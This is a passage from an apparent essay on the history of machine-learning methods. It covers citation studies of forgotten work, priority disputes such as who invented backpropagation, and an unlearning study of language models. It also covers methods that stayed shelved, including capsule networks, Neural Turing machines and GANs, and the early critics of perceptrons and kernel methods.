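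| Diffusion models | Plausible: mattered mostly for large images | No clear role at first, since the 2015 and 2020 tests shared an image collection | Tested: a new prediction target and loss together cut the FID by a factor of four | Plausible: language models that encode descriptions | Plausible: making pictures from text |
| Sparse coding | Tested: reconstruction improved with the computing budget | Plausible: billions of activations to train on | Plausible: fast encoders, though most of the design was old | Required by definition: a large network to inspect | Required by definition: interpreting that network |
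| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Plausible: cheap training runs | Tested: reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing | Plausible: deep reinforcement learning | Plausible: language models that already wrote well | Plausible: general assistants |

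## Reinvention, priority disputes and what citation counts show

### Papers that wake up late

Citation records offer some evidence of whether people had forgotten an old method, while retraining it shows only what it can do. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied papers that attract few citations for years and then suddenly many. Earlier researchers had chosen cut-offs for how few citations such a paper must receive, and for how long, so their results depended on the cut-offs.

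Ke and colleagues' measure, the beauty coefficient B, needs no cut-off. It uses a straight line on a graph, from the citations a paper received in its first year to those in its best year. For each year up to the best one, the height of the line minus the actual count is divided by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. B is the sum of these numbers. Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 4 and 10 in year 5. The line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. If the paper had received 2 citations a year from year 1 to year 4, B would be 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

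Across 22 million papers, B varied smoothly up to 11,600, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. But the great majority of papers had low values, and an ignored paper is still unlikely to be recognized later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. That count excludes papers whose citations rose later. For medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of delayed recognition at about one in a thousand, using different cut-offs.

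Papers that were recognized late often owed their recognition to another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 such papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside their own discipline. For example, a 1977 anthropology paper describing a small social network went almost unnoticed for 30 years, until network scientists began using its data to test their algorithms. This resembles the revivals that a new use made possible.

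However, a paper can go largely uncited while its idea is widely used. The papers with the 15 highest values of B include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, whose citations took off only in 2002. The method had been standard long before then, and Olshausen and Field compared sparse coding with it in 1996. People who used it cited a later source or none at all. Citation counts for the original paper therefore overstate how much a field has forgotten an idea that has become common knowledge.

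### The shrinking age of references

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the age of the works cited in about 71,500 papers on language processing. Around 62% of the cited works were published in the five years before the paper that cited them. The share that were at least ten years old rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to deep learning, and later to transformers.

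Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the average age of a cited work fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022 in all four AI fields they examined, while it stayed roughly flat in the rest of computer science. They attribute the fall to rapid progress rather than bias. Growth in the number of papers could also produce much of it. If that number doubles every two years, half of all papers are less than two years old, so someone who picked references at random would cite mostly new work.

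*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that the average age of cited papers had declined in many of the 20 fields it studied. The largest falls from earlier peaks were in language processing (12.8%) and machine learning (5.5%). After a correction for the number of papers, the fall in language processing was still 10.4%. But the correction divides the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, so the result falls as that number grows, even if the average age stays the same. The correction therefore can't rule out growth in the number of papers as the cause.

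*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that 2025 papers on reward models, one of the revived methods, cited works that were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, which also score a model's output. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, report that industry-funded papers cite more recent work than unfunded ones, which matters because company laboratories led many of the revivals. These figures do not establish that anyone missed useful work. As Singh and colleagues point out, deciding whether an omitted paper was good and relevant takes expert judgement.

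### If most discoveries happen twice

Forgetting a discovery does little harm if somebody soon makes it again. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such repeated discovery is normal. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his proposal that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation".

Merton had 264 historical cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on 12,564 influential papers. They looked for groups of papers that had each displaced the same predecessor, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without the old one. For instance, Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 both reformulated results that Gödel had published in 1931. Li and colleagues found many such groups and concluded that breakthroughs usually come in multiples. But two papers can displace the same predecessor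 with different discoveries, so the method probably counts too many. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classed 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those 64 cases the same people had spread their findings over several publications.

Merton's thesis implies that forgetting an idea should delay progress least in crowded fields and most in neglected ones, where shelved ideas tend to be. If ten groups work on a problem and each has a 5% chance a year of finding a lost idea, the chance that at least one finds it in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The average wait is then two and a half years, compared with 20 years for a single group.

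Real waits vary more than this, since Li and colleagues found that multiples cluster far more than independent chances of equal size would produce. Waits can also be long. *Re-inventing Willis* lists a random growth process that Simon described in 1955 and physicists rediscovered in 1992 and 1999. Lists of multiples can't include ideas that nobody rediscovered, or rediscoveries that nobody matched with the original.

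### Who invented backpropagation

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of the networks described so far, is the most famous case of independent rediscovery in machine learning. Its mathematics came from outside the field. Liu notes in *backstory of backpropagation* that control theorists already knew a closely related method in the 1950s. *Who invented backpropagation?* sets out the case made by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, for crediting Seppo Linnainmaa. Linnainmaa described the efficient general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying it to neural networks in 1974.

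Neither Linnainmaa's nor Werbos's work on backpropagation had much influence at first. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish, about rounding errors, and Liu finds that almost nobody cited it before the 2010s. According to Liu, Werbos had the method in 1971 but struggled to publish it until about 1982. David Rumelhart worked it out again that year, and his 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous by showing what networks could learn with it.

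Rumelhart knew about Frank Rosenblatt's unsuccessful 1962 attempt to send errors backwards through a network, and started from a rule for single-layer networks by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. In a 1995 interview he said he had not known about Werbos's work and conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship". *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (Cai and Yuan, 2020) reports that Hinton has also said he did not invent backpropagation. The remaining dispute is about what deserves credit. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus presents the argument that Werbos marketed his work badly but that good marketing does not confer priority.

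The missing connection between control theory and neural networks probably did delay progress here. Widrow's group spent years trying to train two layers, and Widrow recalled that they badly wanted something like backpropagation. But the control theorists' mathematics alone would not have been enough. The group's artificial neurons jumped abruptly between two values, which leaves no useful gradient, so the group would also have had to replace them with smooth ones.

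Even some researchers who knew about backpropagation doubted it. When Rumelhart explained it in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in poor solutions, then spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. When he later asked ten students for a volunteer to program backpropagation, all refused. Terrence Sejnowski tried it and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. Ignorance of earlier work may have delayed backpropagation by up to 12 years, counting from Linnainmaa's thesis, and doubt among people who knew the method delayed it by two or three more.

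### Fast weights and linear attention

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that continually rewrites the weights of a second, "fast" one. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this is formally equivalent to linear attention. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) explains that, in the simplest version, each step adds the product of a value and a key to the fast network's weights, which gives the same running sum that linear attention keeps as its memory.

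Schmidhuber therefore calls the 1991 system the first kind of transformer, according to *Five Months in Munich* by akmaier, who asks readers in the subtitle not to erase "the decades that made it scale". The mathematical claim is sound for linear attention but weaker for the 2017 transformer, whose softmax attention has no fixed-size memory. The 2017 team also made attention work on large translation tasks. Their paper doesn't cite the fast-weight papers, which suggests that they reached their design by another route, though some of them may have read those papers.

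In this case, remembering the old work improved the new method. Once they had the equivalence, Schlag and colleagues could see that a purely additive memory has a limited capacity. They replaced the addition with a version of Widrow and Hoff's delta rule, which corrects the value already stored under a key. Gated DeltaNet uses this kind of correction and is named after the rule.

### Highway and residual networks

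The third dispute turns on seven months in 2015. Very deep networks were hard to train, and two groups gave each layer a way to pass its input on. In May, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, in which a learned gate T, between 0 and 1, mixes the layer's calculation H(x) with its input x:

y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x

In December, He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which drop the gate: y = F(x) + x.

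Schmidhuber regards the ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open. A more general highway formula has separate gates for H(x) and x, and fixing both at 1 does give a ResNet. In the version above, however, a layer that adds more of its own output carries forward less of its input. If each of 100 layers passes on 90% of x, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the original input arrives directly, whereas a ResNet passes on all of it. Kaiming He and colleagues made a related argument, and added that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at depths of over 100 layers. Their own 152-layer network won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

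The ResNet group cited the highway work and called it concurrent, so we know they had read it. The basic idea is older than both, since Liu finds connections that skip layers in Rosenblatt's 1962 book. The highway group published a general form first, and the ResNet group found the simpler form that worked at great depth. The two papers appeared a few months apart, too soon for the first to have been forgotten.

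### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

These arguments reached a wider public when John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credited Hopfield with a network that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton with a method that finds properties in data by itself. In a mailing-list thread, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that the two had republished, without citation, methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun'ichi Amari in Japan had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He said this may have been unintentional at first, but argued that it became deliberate when later surveys still left out the original work.

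Christian Bauckhage replied to criticism of the prize in the Lamarr Institute's *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). He accepts that Amari and William Little each described Hopfield's kind of network in the 1970s, but credits Hopfield with seeing that the network's activity minimises an energy, which connected it to physics. He also notes that the committee cited Hinton for Boltzmann machines, so whether the prize was deserved does not depend on the long dispute over backpropagation.

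The two sides mostly address different questions. Both agree that Amari's network came first, and Bauckhage bases his defence on what Hopfield added. Whether the laureates plagiarised depends on what they knew and when, which neither the similarity of the equations nor the field's later success can establish. Schmidhuber is a party to several of these disputes, which is a reason to check his claims, though his dates for the early papers are mostly correct.

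### Making a model forget an algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to try something similar to rerunning history without a particular idea. They trained models to forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. During this training, a judge model rewarded only answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the target algorithm.

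Each model then got a programming problem with a time limit that only an algorithm about as fast as the lost one could meet. It could run code, submit solutions and receive feedback from a copy of itself. There were 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels. The table shows the success rates of Gemma 4 12B, the largest of the three models.

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
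|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (stretch of a list with the largest sum) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest routes with negative costs) | 34.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Strassen (faster matrix multiplication) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| Average of all 20 | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The other two models averaged 30.1% and 6.6% without hints. Nine of the 20 algorithms, mostly the harder ones, were never recovered by any model unaided. Feedback raised one model's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% but did not help it find any algorithm it couldn't find without feedback.

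After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Gemma still revealed some knowledge of it in about a quarter of the checks, so its 88.3% result partly reflects memory. After it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%, so its failure to recover that algorithm may reflect general damage. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. They also had an advantage over any human inventor, because they were told that a fast solution existed.

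Even so, the results suggest that the harm from forgetting an idea depends on the idea. A simple one is quickly rediscovered once someone poses the right problem. A general hint helped none of the three models with Strassen's method. A step-by-step description raised Gemma's success rate to 88.3% but the second model's only to 25.0%, and the third still failed every time. Preserving a hard idea may therefore require full papers and code, not just a vague memory that something once worked.

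### Lost time or lost credit

None of the five revivals is a clear case of delay caused by forgetting. The groups that brought back mixtures of experts and preference-based learning cited the early papers and built on them. The parts of a fast recurrent layer had been in print together since 2018, and several groups had applied sparse coding to language before the large laboratories did. Diffusion comes closest, because Song did not know of the 2015 paper when he found a related method in 2019. Reading it might have saved him some work, but his independent work also supplied half of what made the 2020 model succeed.

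Backpropagation is the most likely case of a real delay, though the slow computers of the 1970s would have limited what an earlier start could achieve. In the other disputes, researchers mainly lost credit. That matters to them and may discourage others from working on unfashionable ideas, but it did not keep the methods out of use.

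## Methods that stayed shelved and the bias of success stories

People usually write a method's history after it becomes important, so methods that were never revived seldom have one. Drawing lessons only from the five revivals is therefore survivorship bias. The success rate could be almost anything, since five revivals would be 10% of 50 shelved methods but 0.1% of 5,000.

Advice from prize-winners has the same flaw. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the 2024 Nobel Prize, tells anyone with a belief, "don't give up on it until you understand why that belief is wrong". Hinton persisted with neural networks for decades and turned out to be right. He also persisted with capsule networks, which grew out of ideas he published in 1979, but most of the field has dropped them. Persistence therefore can't explain why only one of the two succeeded.

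### A common trait that predicts little

Even a single case history can show what changed before a revival and refute the claim that a method neglected for 20 years never returns. But histories of successes can't establish how often shelved methods return, or whether a condition the successes share, such as those in the table of enabling conditions, makes a return more likely. That depends on how many of the failures share it too.

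An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a field has shelved 200 methods and 8 of them have returned.

| | Returned | Did not return | Share that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed more computing power | 7 | 120 | 5.5% |
| Did not need it | 1 | 72 | 1.4% |
| All methods | 8 | 192 | 4.0% |

Seven of the eight methods that returned had needed more computing power, but so had 120 of the 192 that failed. Knowing that a method needed it therefore raises its chance of returning only from 4% to 5.5%. If only 12 of the failures had needed it, the chance would be 7 in 19, or 37%. A historian who studied only the eight returns would see the same strong pattern in both cases and could not tell them apart. Even the full record would leave some doubt, because if the need for computing power made no difference, at least seven of the eight returns would still share it about one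 time in seven.

### Capsule networks

Convolutional networks can recognise an object anywhere in an image, but they need many examples to recognise it from new angles. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried to solve this with capsules, which are groups of neurons that output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the vectors of the capsules in the next layer and sends more of its output to those whose vectors match its predictions. For instance, if the capsules for an eye and a mouth predict the same face, they activate the capsule for that face together.

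At first, a capsule divides its output equally among its possible parents. In each round, the network adds the dot product of the capsule's prediction and the parent's vector to a running total for each parent. A softmax then turns the totals into new shares. With two parents and dot products of 0.8 and −0.2, the shares change from 50% each to 73% and 27% after one round.

In the first tests on handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. Capsules did less well on colour photographs. Seven capsule networks together misclassified 10.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on them. Sabour and colleagues compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000,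 which had also needed many small improvements before they outperformed established methods. Their comparison relied on a method that had been revived successfully, and someone could have made the same argument for almost any promising method that later failed.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions of the capsule network and found no sign that they learned the hierarchy of parts and wholes they were designed to learn. In one typical network, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to nearly the same targets whatever the image showed. By the fourth layer, only about 6 of the 16 capsules were ever active, because the gradients reaching the others had shrunk towards zero. The best capsule network on ImageNet had an accuracy of 60%, while leading convolutional networks and transformers reached about 90%. Capsules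 also run slowly on GPUs, as Hooker pointed out, but faster hardware would not stop the gradients from shrinking.

According to Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, more data and more varied training images also fixed much of what was wrong with convolutional networks, which left capsules with little to offer. In 2026, capsules are still used for small or specialised tasks. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses them to recognise fruit, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them because they work well on small data sets.

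### Layer-by-layer training with Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine learns which patterns are typical of its data. It has a layer of visible units v for the data and a layer of hidden units h. It gives each combination of their values a probability proportional to exp(a·v + b·h + vᵀWh), where a, b and W are learned. Units in the same layer are not connected, so a computer can work out all the hidden units at once from the visible ones.

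In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh used restricted Boltzmann machines to train a deep network one layer at a time. The first machine learned from images, the next from the first one's hidden units, and so on. A slower procedure then adjusted all the layers together. The resulting network made fewer mistakes on handwritten digits than an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, and the method seemed to offer a way to train deep networks in general.

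Within a few years, larger labelled data sets, faster chips and simpler non-linear functions had made unsupervised pretraining unnecessary. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 did not use it, although Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton still expected that it would help. Hinton has since compared Boltzmann machines, which had been used for this pretraining, to an enzyme that gets a reaction over a barrier.

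Boltzmann machines remain in use outside mainstream AI. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) applies them to physics. *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (2026) uses them to combine data sets and still trains them layer by layer.

### Neural Turing machines

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a neural network a separate memory, a table of numbers it could read and write, hoping it would learn simple programs from examples. The network reads a weighted sum of all the rows rather than a single row, so that gradients can pass through the reading step. The sum is Σ wᵢMᵢ, where Mᵢ is row i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The network can set the weights by content, favouring rows similar to a key, or by location, moving its focus to a neighbouring row.

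Moving the focus blurs it. If each move sends 80% of the weight to the intended row and 10% to each neighbour, only 66% is on the intended row after two moves. The network therefore sharpens the weights by raising them to a power and rescaling them. Squaring and rescaling weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 puts 97% of the weight on the middle row.

Graves and colleagues tested the Neural Turing Machine on five small tasks, including copying and sorting. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, while an LSTM failed soon after 20. But the team released no code, and others had trouble reproducing the results. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) examines seven public versions, several of which sometimes crashed in training or learned slowly. Five filled the memory with random numbers at the start, and this alone kept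 the network from learning to copy in the time allowed. When Collier and Beel filled the memory with a small constant instead, their version learned all three tasks they tried.

The design also had to process its input one step at a time. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, removed that limit with the parallel scan, much as the minGRU had done for recurrent networks. Their version ran 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than the original. They trained both versions on six toy problems with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 120. The best runs of both versions solved every problem perfectly, while the best transformer score was 65%. But only 35% of the original version's runs and 55% of the new version's were perfect. The new version also relies on training data that spells out the intermediate steps, and nobody has shown that either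 version works at the scale of a modern language model.

### Generative adversarial networks

Unlike the other three, GANs led image generation for years before diffusion displaced them. Their images can lack variety, and their two competing networks are hard to train together.

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In an ordinary GAN, the second network, the discriminator, scores each image separately, and the generator can succeed by pushing all its images just across a single boundary between fake and real. Their loss instead depends on the difference between the scores of a fake image and a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real image. They also penalised steep gradients in the discriminator. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, their generator produced all of them. With the same penalties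 and the ordinary loss, it produced 693.

They then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, and measured the FID on photographs of faces after a short training run.

| Version | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features and tricks | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern network design as well | 7.05 |

Most of the improvement came from the network design. Huang and colleagues say the new loss mattered because it made training stable enough to change that design. After full training, their model scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 (lower is better). They had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

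Others soon applied GANs to larger images. On 256-pixel ImageNet, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass, and *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reached 1.56. The best diffusion model in Hyun and colleagues' comparison scored 1.13 but needed 500 passes. GANs are no longer the only fast method, though. In the same month, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported 1.29 in one pass with a different method, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) improved on that in October. Like text diffusion, GANs are under active study but have not been revived.

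### How the count depends on names

Parts of some of these methods are everywhere in current AI.

| Method | What most of the field dropped | What is still in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Routing by agreement | Nothing specific |
| Boltzmann pretraining | Training one layer at a time | Learning from unlabelled data before training for a task |
| Neural Turing machines | A focus that moves from row to row | Looking up memory by content |
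| GANs | A generator trained mainly against a discriminator | Discriminators that help to train other models |

Language models learn from unlabelled text before their later training, so the idea behind the 2006 method arguably became one of the most successful in AI. Latent diffusion uses an autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues trained partly against a discriminator. The case for neural Turing machines is weaker. Collier and Beel note that the machines' content lookup works much like attention, but Graves and colleagues had listed earlier work on attention among their precursors. The moving focus was more distinctive, and Faria and Candido Junior kept it and dropped the lookup.

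If any surviving part counts as a revival, three of the four failures become successes, and eight of the nine methods have returned. A stricter definition, which requires essentially the original method, leaves only three because it excludes today's mixtures of experts, which no longer run every expert, and today's recurrent layers, which no longer compute their gates from the previous memory.

### Drawing a fair sample

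Five successes and four failures can't give a success rate, even with an agreed definition, because all four failures were famous and most shelved methods never were. Air Street Press is similarly selective in listing near misses such as brain-inspired chips and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices. It concludes that methods that scale beat theoretically elegant ones. But diffusion was elegant and succeeded, and a list of failures can't show how many other elegant methods succeeded.

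A fair sample would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every method in a 1995 conference programme or textbook. The researcher would first define what counts as the same method, a shelved method and a returned one. One person would then record each method's promise and known obstacles using only documents from the time. Another, who had not seen those notes, would find out what happened to each method. The sample would still have gaps, because textbooks favour methods that have already done well and conference programmes leave out rejected papers. It would also need to be large, because if 4 of 100 methods had returned, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 10%.

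None of the surveys and histories behind these nine cases does this. The citation studies come closest, because they did not start from famous examples, but they tracked papers rather than methods.

### Methods that may still return

Defenders of a shelved method can reply that it may still return. A list of failed methods drawn up in 2015 could well have included mixtures of experts, which took 26 years to return, and capsule networks have had only nine years so far. Any count of revived methods made today therefore understates how many will eventually return.

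In the invented example, if the 200 methods have been shelved for an average of 20 years, there have been 8 returns in about 4,000 method-years, or 0.2% a year. At that rate, seven or eight of the remaining 192 would return in the next 20 years. The share that had returned would roughly double to about 8%, and more than 180 methods would still be on the shelf. The reply applies equally to every method that has not returned, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

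Evidence about why a particular method failed is more useful for that choice. *FastCaps* (2025) describes a way to run capsule networks faster on programmable chips by removing parts of the network and simplifying the routing. That would help if speed were the main obstacle, but Mitterreiter and colleagues found faults in what the networks learn, so reviving them successfully would probably require a different design. The case for reviving GANs is stronger, because researchers have identified specific faults in their training and got better results after fixing them.

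## Neural networks before 2012 and what their critics knew

Most researchers gave up on neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and again in the late 1990s. Critics and supporters left detailed records in both periods, so we can check what they knew at the time.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron and the XOR problem

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, began work on the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple pictures. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I version, which had 400 light sensors, 512 detectors each connected to up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Learning changed only the weights between detectors and outputs, so it counts as a single-layer network. Rosenblatt proved that if any weights could solve a task, his learning rule would find such weights in a finite number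 of steps.

For some tasks, no suitable weights exist. An output unit with two inputs gives 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. No choice of w₁, w₂ and θ makes this unit compute exclusive-or (XOR), which requires a 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

| Inputs | Required output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
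| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

If w₁ and w₂ are both above θ, their sum is above 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. That contradicts the last row, so no weights work.

Adding one hidden unit lets a perceptron compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The hidden unit h gives 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The output unit gives 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is correctly 0.

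J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer neural networks in 1961, eight years before Minsky and Papert (1969) published *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt published a list of 15 open problems in 1962. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, calls it a myth that *Perceptrons* revealed the XOR problem and so ended research on neural networks, because McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. Everyone in the field knew that hidden units would help, but nobody had a reliable rule for training them.

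### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, asked which patterns a single-layer perceptron could recognise if each detector saw only a small part of the picture. They proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points is odd, the general form of XOR, only if at least one detector sees every point.

Another proof concerns whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the score simply add. If the original figure scores −1 and a score above 0 means "one piece", each change must add more than 1, say 1.5. Both together then bring the score to 2, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. This is the XOR problem again, with the two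 ends as inputs.

Detectors that take input from scattered points do little better. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, some would each need input from many hundreds of points. For certain patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. An ordinary computer program can do the same task with little memory by erasing one piece and checking whether anything is left.

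These results were a strong argument against building ever larger single-layer machines. Minsky and Papert also judged the experiments of perhaps a hundred groups "generally disappointing", because the machines did well on simple problems but much worse on harder ones.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about networks with several trained layers. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. The judgement was wrong, and O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", though Minsky and Papert had presented it as a guess.

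### How a limited proof became a general refutation

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people also cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. A model of human perception could therefore fail that test without being a bad model. Block added that the single-layer machine had only been a first step.

By then few researchers were left to work on neural networks. Widrow's group at Stanford, still unable to train two layers, moved to adaptive antennas in the mid-1960s, where its single-layer learning rule worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute met the same obstacle as its money ran out, and turned to Shakey, a mobile robot built on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Rosenblatt carried on but could not get large grants. A former official told Olazaran that the Office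 of Naval Research could offer $40,000 to $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read the 1969 proofs in *Perceptrons* as a case against all neural networks because symbolic AI had become an established field with its own money and authority. Papert's account in *One AI or Many?* (1988) partly supports this. He admitted to some hostility and to wanting to stop funds going to misleading applications, and wrote that the book had demonstrated much less than its readers believed.

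Olazaran shows convincingly that the common reading went far beyond the proofs. His work is less reliable on how much the technical difficulties mattered, because his 1991 thesis assumes from the start that technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and so cannot explain why it ended that way. His own interviews suggest that the difficulties did matter. Both Stanford-area groups left the field before the book appeared, and their members said a main reason was the failure to train more than one layer.

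A minority of neural network researchers kept working through the 1970s by moving closer to neuroscience and psychology, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States, and Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Early in that decade, Werbos asked Minsky to support his work on backpropagation. According to Liu, Minsky refused because biologists held that neurons send only ones and zeros, which was a poor reason to reject an engineering method.

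### The case for support vector machines

Backpropagation brought neural networks back in the 1980s, but by the early 2000s many researchers preferred kernel methods, especially support vector machines. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recalls a 2008 Princeton course that gave the writer the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater".

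A support vector machine looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on both sides. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b))

Here yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of example xᵢ, φ turns an input into a fixed list of features, w and b define the boundary, and C sets the penalty for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. This function is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

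The list of features can be enormous, because the program never writes it out. It needs only the products K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which a simple formula called a kernel gives directly. The kernel (x·x′ + 1)², for example, covers every product of two inputs. That is enough for XOR, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases. The product x₁x₂ replaces the hidden unit, but the designer supplies it in advance, so the machine does not have to learn it.

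The method also came with guarantees. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. If we remove any other example and retrain, the boundary doesn't move and still classifies that example correctly. The error rate on new examples, averaged over possible training sets, is therefore at most the expected share of support vectors. If 50 of 1,000 training examples are typically support vectors, the expected error rate is at most about 5%. Neural networks had no guarantees as useful, and their results depended on the starting weights and many settings.

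On small data sets, support vector machines were at least competitive with neural networks. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues compared a support vector machine with LeCun's own convolutional network, using 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and both misread about 0.8% of the test digits. But kernel methods scale badly because the standard form may have to compare every pair of training examples. That makes 1.8 billion pairs for 60,000 images and 720 billion for 1.2 million.

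### Reasons to persist, and the people who did

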